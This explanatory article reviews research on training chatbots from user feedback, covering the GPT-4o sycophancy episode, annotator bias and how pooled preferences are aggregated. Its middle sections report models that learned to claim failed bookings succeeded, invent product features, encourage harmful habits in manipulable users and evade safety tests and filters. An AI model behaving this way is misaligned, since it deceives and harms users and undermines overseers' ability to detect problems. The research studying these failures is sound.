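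A revised reader first checked whether the reply contained a clear verdict on the result. On recorded replies, it misread 1% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 16% for the earlier version. Four of the next five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were failures. The stricter reader accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that had access to the true results. Kongsilp does not know whether this shortage caused the decline.

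Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores. This link is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test because all the models start at about the same level. Of 20 runs that relied on a reader, in seven the model learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less, compared with none of the other 13.

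### What the user cannot see

The simulated customers in the shop always knew whether they had bought the right thing. Kongsilp's last experiment removed that advantage. The model acted as a customer-service agent for an airline and a retailer, changing bookings and orders in a database that the customer, played by Gemini, could not see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly and said that was all they needed.

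These customers were sincere and the reader understood them correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures. Training on them lowered the larger model's success rate on the test tasks from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, partly because the model's successes came mostly from airline tasks and it got worse at the others. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on the airline tasks, where the models that learned from customers succeeded 2% of the time and those that learned from true outcomes succeeded 35% of the time.

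Interpreting users' reactions more accurately would not have helped, because users can't convey information they don't have. Suppose the agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks, and customers who can't see the result thank it 70% of the time whether it succeeds or fails. Out of 100 conversations, 14 successes and 56 failures end in thanks. Failures therefore make up 80% of the conversations that end in thanks, the same share as in all 100.

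Users can even react more favorably to failures than to successes. Before any training, the reader found a clear "yes" after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after 6% of completed airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. Some airline tasks count as successes only if the agent refuses a request that the rules forbid, which probably explains part of this reversal. As with the refusals in WildChat, the correct response made the customer unhappy.

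Kongsilp's models were tiny by current standards and all the customers were simulated, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But a user's reply can only convey what the user is able to judge, whatever the size of the model. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract they haven't read can judge only whether the summary is clear. If they say thanks, the company learns that the summary was readable, but very little about whether it left out a penalty clause.

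One remedy is to combine users' replies with results that a program can check. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes training that keeps the final outcome of a task as the main reward and uses the user's next message to help judge which steps went well or badly. This improved average results for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, again with simulated users. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where users' reactions were especially informative, and results in some other areas got worse.

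Kongsilp suggests waiting for later actions instead, such as a returned parcel, a cancelled booking or the same request a week later. A polite customer may thank the agent for the wrong shoes but will probably still send them back. But such evidence arrives late and still depends on someone noticing the mistake. A customer whose refund went to an old card may discover this on next month's statement, or may never check the statement.

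## Does training on user approval produce flattery and manipulation?

Users sometimes approve of bad results by mistake, as when a customer thanks an agent for the wrong shoes. It is more dangerous if the model learns to cause such mistakes, which can happen because training rewards whatever earns approval. The milder result is sycophancy, which means flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In experiments with simulated users, models have also learned to lie and to single out users who are easy to influence.

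### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

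Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

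The A/B test was a weak safeguard because OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of feedback it had just trained on. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in these tests.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

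OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account is more cautious, calling the explanation an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part". Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs reward or reports a test of the update without it. The episode is strong evidence that a company's usual checks can miss sycophancy, but it does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

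OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

### Approval now, consequences later

Users normally rate an answer before they act on it, so the rating depends on what they expect to happen. The answer shapes that expectation. A model can get a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic about bad advice.

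In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the price and features of three products, but the customer, played by a language model, had to ask about them. The customer then bought one or none and rated the service. The researchers separately scored the outcome, giving 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that lacked a required feature. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

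When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. The trained chatbot had learned to earn good ratings by creating false beliefs, and it told the customer that two of them had 8K.

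Flattery works in much the same way, but its consequences are often harder to trace. If a chatbot assures someone that they were right in a quarrel with their sister, they feel better immediately. The harm may be that they never apologize, and they may never connect that with the chatbot.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early controlled test of how far this could go. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Over several rounds, it talked to simulated users, received the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained on them with KTO. The conversations covered four situations:

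- People described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, to a therapy chatbot.
- People asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it.
- People asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- People asked questions that revealed their political views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use when users wanted encouragement. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the third situation, the model left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. In the fourth, it agreed with even extreme opinions. Similar changes appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

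At first, every simulated user was willing to reward bad answers. This was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sound advice.

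Such a small group is enough because a model can earn more approval by treating it differently. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 give a thumbs-up only when the chatbot encourages them, and the other 980 do so only for sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 thumbs-ups, and giving everyone encouragement earns 20. A model that can tell the groups apart can give each the response it rewards and earn all 1,000. To the company, this would look like a small improvement in satisfaction, from 98% to 100%.

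Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant went from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble recognising this as harmful.

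Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the changes. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored no differently from the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, since it usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

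Williams and colleagues used simulated users because of the cost and ethical problems of using real people. They instructed the simulated users to reward certain harmful answers, so the results show what training can do if such people exist, not how many there are. The researchers also call their setup for first-time risks unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience after taking the harmful action.

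*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests first published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people change their beliefs or decisions about public policy, money and health. Its participants were in the US, the UK and India. But it tests finished models and does not train them on the participants' ratings.

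Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a training experiment with an AI judge in place of users. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. Then they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values rather than suppressing them made the model about 3 percentage points more likely to agree with claims that called for correction. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The 3-point difference is much smaller than the effect Williams and colleagues found, but the judge was not a user whom the model could learn to manipulate. Neither study shows whether a large current model trained on real users' ratings would learn to pick out vulnerable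 people.

### How people rate flattering answers

A study with real people gives better evidence that flattery earns higher ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One set of questions used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

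Two experiments tested how people respond to sycophantic replies. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

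| Participants' ratings | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morality | +6% | +9% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

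In both experiments, quality ratings were about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. That difference is modest for one conversation, but a company that trains on millions of ratings would easily detect it.

The comparison probably overstates the appeal of flattery over ordinary candour. In the second experiment, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would give such an adviser a low rating even if they welcomed tactful criticism. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of condemnation.

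A later version of the research appeared in *Science*. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that this version included more than 2,400 participants and that the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did on general advice and the Reddit disputes. Participants again trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more likely to say they would return to it. They also rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, perhaps because the models seldom said outright that the user was right. When someone asked about pretending to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend, the reply praised a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

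*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. If people can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, asking them to rate its honesty or fairness will not stop training from rewarding flattery.

### Annotators reward agreement too

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that paid annotators also reward agreement, even though they have no personal stake in the answer. A company that went back to using them might therefore not avoid these problems. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic, had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's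 views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers then showed crowdworkers one answer that argued persuasively for the misconception and another that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Those who preferred the wrong answer had found its argument convincing. Vanity can't explain their choice, because the mistaken belief wasn't their own. The crowdworkers were not allowed to look anything up, and annotators who can check facts would probably do better.

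The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It usually rated a correction with a full explanation above a sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it rated the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections of human judgements more directly. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users of a public website. Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues also used, comes from crowdworkers acting as users. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture a range of values. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows differences in percentage points, and a positive number means people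 chose the more agreeable answer more often.

| Type of claim | Real users | Crowdworkers | Annotators in five countries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless. The last row is more worrying. When a moral claim deserved correction, real users strongly favoured agreement, crowdworkers favoured it slightly, and the annotators in five countries leaned against it. The users' preference for agreement was also stronger when the stakes were high.

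These figures suggest that careful selection and instruction of annotators can reduce the problem. But they don't isolate the effect of being a user, because the three groups saw different questions and answers under different rules. A vote on a chatbot comparison website also differs from a thumbs-up in the middle of a personal conversation.

Training can also magnify a weak preference, as the earlier bread example showed. Among the Chatbot Arena comparisons where one answer was more agreeable, that answer won about 59% of the time. If two answers were equally likely before training and differed only in agreeableness, training with a β of 0.1 would make the model give the more agreeable one about 97% of the time. For the annotators in five countries, the corresponding figures are 52% and 73%. Real answers differ in many other ways, including accuracy, which can favour the less agreeable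 answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested this mechanism across several models and datasets, and found that the reward's bias towards agreement predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

### How much was there already

Not all sycophancy comes from training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on each copy, measuring whether it abandoned a correct answer when challenged, echoed the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

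After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning came during a stage that followed preference training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions went from 82% to 93.5%.

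Earlier evidence is mixed on when in training sycophancy begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found it in models that had only been pretrained, but a later test on OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce the finding. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and some types of sycophancy increased during that stage.

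Yang and colleagues make a good case that removing user ratings would not remove sycophancy. But they studied fixed sets of comparisons, not a reward based on live ratings. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may also come from older chatbots that were trained on human preferences, in which case those preferences would still be an indirect cause. And a high starting level of sycophancy does not explain why GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic in April 2025. A change in the rewards remains a plausible explanation for that increase.

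### What might reduce the problem

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. Under a combined reward, a flattering answer beats a candid one if

approval weight × flattery's lead in approval > other weight × flattery's deficit on the other rewards

Lowering the weight on approval helps when another reward gives the flattering answer a lower score. It doesn't help when the other rewards don't measure the harm, because nothing then offsets approval, and even a tiny weight on it can make the harmful answer score higher overall. Meta's model said "bye" too often even at the lower of the two approval weights Meta tried. A company therefore needs a reward that penalises sycophancy as well as a lower weight on approval.

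Sharma and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce sycophancy. They added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored an answer. The answers it then selected were less sycophantic, but there was still plenty of room for improvement. In another test, they asked a model to write 4,096 sycophantic answers about each misconception and had the reward model pick the best without the added request. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks failed to correct the user, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose the most truthful answer.

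Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend fixing the data before training by recruiting a more representative group of annotators and checking for cases where people rewarded agreement with a bad claim. This seems sensible, although they did not train a model on the corrected data to see whether it helped.

Testing for sycophancy before release would address the gap that OpenAI identified. The test must distinguish warranted agreement from flattery, or developers may end up with a model that argues with people who are right. It must also resemble the conversations used in training, since general tests missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. Reading the model's answers to users who seem dependent or easily led would be a better check for such manipulation, but only the company has those conversations.

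Liang and colleagues tried to correct the rating by collecting it later. After the simulated customer made a decision, a language model simulated what happened next, and the customer rated the chatbot after seeing that outcome. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot gains nothing by making false promises as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said.

They then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 people, who shopped for products that met specific requirements. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings made after the simulated outcome.

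| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome. An ordinary A/B test based on those ratings would probably not have distinguished the chatbot that misled its customers from the one that served them well.

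The delayed ratings also improved the model's performance on general tests of truthfulness, but barely changed its score on a separate test of sycophancy, which fell from 68.5% to 66.7% (lower is better). The shopping task was also unusually easy to judge, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact. Nobody can simulate with the same confidence whether a couple should separate. Real outcomes would be better evidence, but the company would have to wait for them and ask people to report them.

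OpenAI promised to emphasise long-term satisfaction, which could help if it means asking people weeks later whether the advice turned out well. OpenAI's two accounts do not explain how it would measure this. Counting return visits would be a poor substitute, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. That measure could reward the same behaviour as a thumbs-up, though more slowly.

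Any of these remedies can go too far. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that giving in to users is one form of a useful ability, revising an answer when new information arrives. Its experiments removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, and it warns that such changes can make a model less responsive to context in general. A chatbot should change its answer when a baker says "No, I said sourdough," because the correction is right, but it should hold its position when a user merely sounds annoyed.

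### Where models stood in 2026

Sycophancy was still common in 2026. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chatbots as of September, such as GPT-5.6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models responded to people who were already leaning towards one side of a decision. Every model gave more considerations for that side than against it, and each model also agreed with users and flattered them on average. Some of this support may have been deserved, since people often lean towards a sensible choice, but probably not all of it was.

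The same study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time and no significant trend in flattery or agreement, so there is little sign that the attention the problem received after April 2025 produced a general improvement. Sycophancy does vary between models, and about 74% of the 102 were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which the researchers used in their main experiment.

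A newer model can be more sycophantic than its predecessor. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where higher is worse. The increase from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 was small but statistically significant. Gemini 3.0's score was not significantly different from Gemini 2.0's.

Scores from a blank conversation may also understate how much sycophancy regular users get. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised the rate, even when that person was not the current user, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse,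 though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

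## Whose preferences win when feedback is pooled?

Users can want different things from an honest chatbot. One baker may want the chemistry of gluten and another a single sentence about rising times, but a shared model has the same weights for both. Pooled feedback favours some users over others because some people rate far more often than the rest, and because of how training merges conflicting judgements into one score. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

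### The people who rate

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users rate answers five times as often as everyone else. Among 100 users, those ten supply 50 ratings for every 90 from the other ninety, so their share is

50 / (50 + 90) ≈ 36%

Suppose these frequent raters prefer long answers 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 40% of the time. Users overall then prefer long answers 44% of the time, but the ratings favor them 54% of the time, so a minority preference appears to be a majority one. Training then enlarges the error, as it does with flattery. If β is 0.1 and long and short answers were equally likely before training, the trained model would give long answers about 85% of the time, compared with about 8% if the ratings matched the user base.

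Companies don't publish figures on who uses their feedback buttons, so the public evidence is thin. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% had clicked thumbs up or down, and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Written feedback also varied by region. All these links were fairly weak. People who had never given feedback most often said they hadn't known they could.

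Most respondents reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback. Those who did mostly mentioned language and internet connections. The survey probably understates the effect of language, because people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, had to be fluent in English. The researchers also advertised on AI forums and screened the Prolific recruits for whether they had given feedback, so the results can't show what share of all users give feedback. Over three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men.

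A few enthusiasts can more easily dominate a feedback signal when it is rare, and at Meta users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. Some public projects try to collect judgements from people left out of English-language data. The French government runs a website where anyone can compare two chatbots, though its voters are still volunteers. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French.

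### How one score merges many opinions

Even if every user rated equally often, a reward model would have to give each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

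The Bradley–Terry loss makes the reward model rank answers by their average win rate. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins fewer. The scores settle when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, answers that win more often on average end up with higher scores.

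Suppose users rank three answers to the question about dense bread. A is a full technical explanation, B is a short practical tip, and C is vague encouragement. Of these users, 60% rank them A, B, C, while the other 40% find the technical answer useless and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
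| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. The best-fitting scores imply that 58% of users would choose B over A, but only 40% would.

This result may be right, since nobody ranks B last and 40% of users rank A last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a similar example, with five people choosing a colour, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. The role of C seems harder to defend. If nobody had compared C with anything, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. The company can therefore change which answer wins by choosing which others to show people, even if no user changes their mind.

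The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majority preferences if only one person labels each comparison. OpenAI labelled most of InstructGPT's comparisons that way. So the Borda count result is better evidence of what pooling tends to do than of how any particular commercial model turned out.

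Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college and asks its users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for it. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather read something else. If seeing the information costs 80 users 1 point of benefit each and gives the other 20 users 10 points each, showing it produces a net gain of 120 points, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because the same votes can reflect very different strengths of feeling.

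### How much people disagree

How feedback is pooled wouldn't matter much if people mostly wanted the same answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples chosen to resemble the census. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own opening messages, many of which were about values or controversial subjects at the researchers' request, and rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale.

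The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

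Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses for everybody. They drew small samples of participants, let each sample pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Models picked by American men alone suited the wider US sample less well than models picked by a representative sample. When 100 white Americans chose, the model suited the US sample as a whole at least as well but suited participants who weren't white less well, which a company tracking only average satisfaction would have missed.

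*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is a larger and more recent study from the recruitment company Prolific. In it, 23,404 people in the UK and US talked to two anonymous models side by side, drawn from a set of 28, and chose between them. Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. But ranks can exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-placed models were too close to tell apart.

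These studies measure disagreement about answers that existing models give. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) examines whether the models offer enough variety. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, each person chose among a default answer from a Llama model and three answers that the researchers had written or edited to express different values. The answers differed, for example, in how secular or traditional they were and in whether they stressed self-expression or security.

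People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models' answers in English were nearly all secular and self-expressive, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, as a company might for a comparison, the four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. A grieving user who wants words about faith can't choose them if all four answers are secular. The same limit applies to thumbs ratings, since users can only rate the answers the deployed model produces.

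Zhang and colleagues partly remedied this by asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. When trained on ordinary sets of answers, models barely moved towards any of the four values under standard methods, even when 21 different models had written the answers. With the more varied sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so these experiments show that the method can teach a preference, but not that users would like the outcome.

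The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for more than 2,500 prompts, so researchers can see directly where annotators disagree.

### Counting some ratings more than others

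The usual fix for uneven participation is to reweight the raters. In the first example, counting each frequent rater's clicks at a fifth of their normal value would cut that group's share of the total from 36% to 10%. A company could do something similar by capping how much any one account counts, without knowing anything about its users. Petrova and colleagues went further and adjusted their results to match census figures for age, ethnicity and politics.

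Adjusting for groups requires knowing who belongs to them. Most chatbot users have never told the company their ethnicity or religion, and many would object if it tried to guess. Reweighting also can't supply opinions that nobody gave. If people over 75 make up 10% of users but give only 10 of every 1,000 ratings, each of their ratings, including any clicked by mistake, must count 11 times as much as anyone else's.

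A more basic difficulty is that people choose whether and when to rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones rate the answer, the company gets 80 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs, so only 29% of its ratings are positive. It would get the same counts from a chatbot that satisfied half its users if 1.6% of the satisfied and 4% of the dissatisfied rated the answer, so it can't tell the two chatbots apart from the ratings alone.

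Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, studied this problem at Cisco by simulating selective ratings of answers that GPT-4 had already scored for quality. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Sorting the conversations by topic and reweighting them still left errors of 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points only when they added rough estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond. They think a company can get these estimates from its own feedback records, but the example above suggests that it would also need to ask some users who stayed silent.

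A company can decide in advance whom to ask, instead of correcting the data afterwards. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Mahbub et al., 2026) proposes a way to divide a limited feedback budget among groups according to stated priorities, but someone must still set those priorities. Weighting users equally, countries equally or ratings equally would produce three different models. For a company with mostly American customers, the first two would give very different results.

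Perfect weights would also not solve the merging problem. A group that makes up 10% of users and gets 10% of the influence will still lose nearly every vote in which it disagrees with the rest.

### Changing the voting rule

If ordinary training amounts to Borda count, a developer could choose a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows how to do this by changing the loss used to train the reward model. Each proposed loss corresponds to a particular voting rule with known strengths and faults. A company could then state and defend its choice of rule, which would otherwise be a hidden consequence of the mathematics.

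The best-studied alternative is Nash learning, which looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat in a head-to-head vote. It would always give A in the bread example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared Nash learning with RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by asking how far each could fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction. They assumed that each user chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own scores multiplied by a number s that measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better.

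When each user makes only one comparison, every method can fall short by a factor of at least about s/2. With s at 5, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one more than 99% of the time, yet the best possible method might still deliver only about 40% of the achievable satisfaction. Nash learning matches this limit, even when a drift penalty keeps the model near its starting point. RLHF does worse, since with a drift limit its shortfall can grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no bound. These are mathematically constructed worst cases, so typical losses could be much smaller.

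Nash learning is still majority rule, and in the bread example 40% of users would always get the answer they like least. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a proportional rule, which would give those users a share of the answers. In its simplest form, the chatbot would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. But if the chatbot cannot tell who is asking, only 52% of users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) would get their first choice, compared with 60% if it always gave A. A proportional rule makes more sense when the chatbot can show both answers in one reply, or when a company trains separate models for different groups.

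A reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. Borda count would never do this, but a real reward model can't set each answer's score freely, because it scores answers by shared features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that comparisons have more influence on how the model is fitted when they are more common or when the answers differ more. The model may then get a rarer or subtler comparison wrong even though every voter agrees on it. More flexible reward models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, did not rule this out. Balancing the data prevented it, at least in an idealised case where the comparisons covered every kind of difference evenly, but the reward model could still go against a majority.

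### Putting the worst-off group first

Another option is to judge a model by the group it serves least well. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first measured how poorly a single reward model can represent a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, varied the ratio of the groups in the training data, and tested how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

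| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

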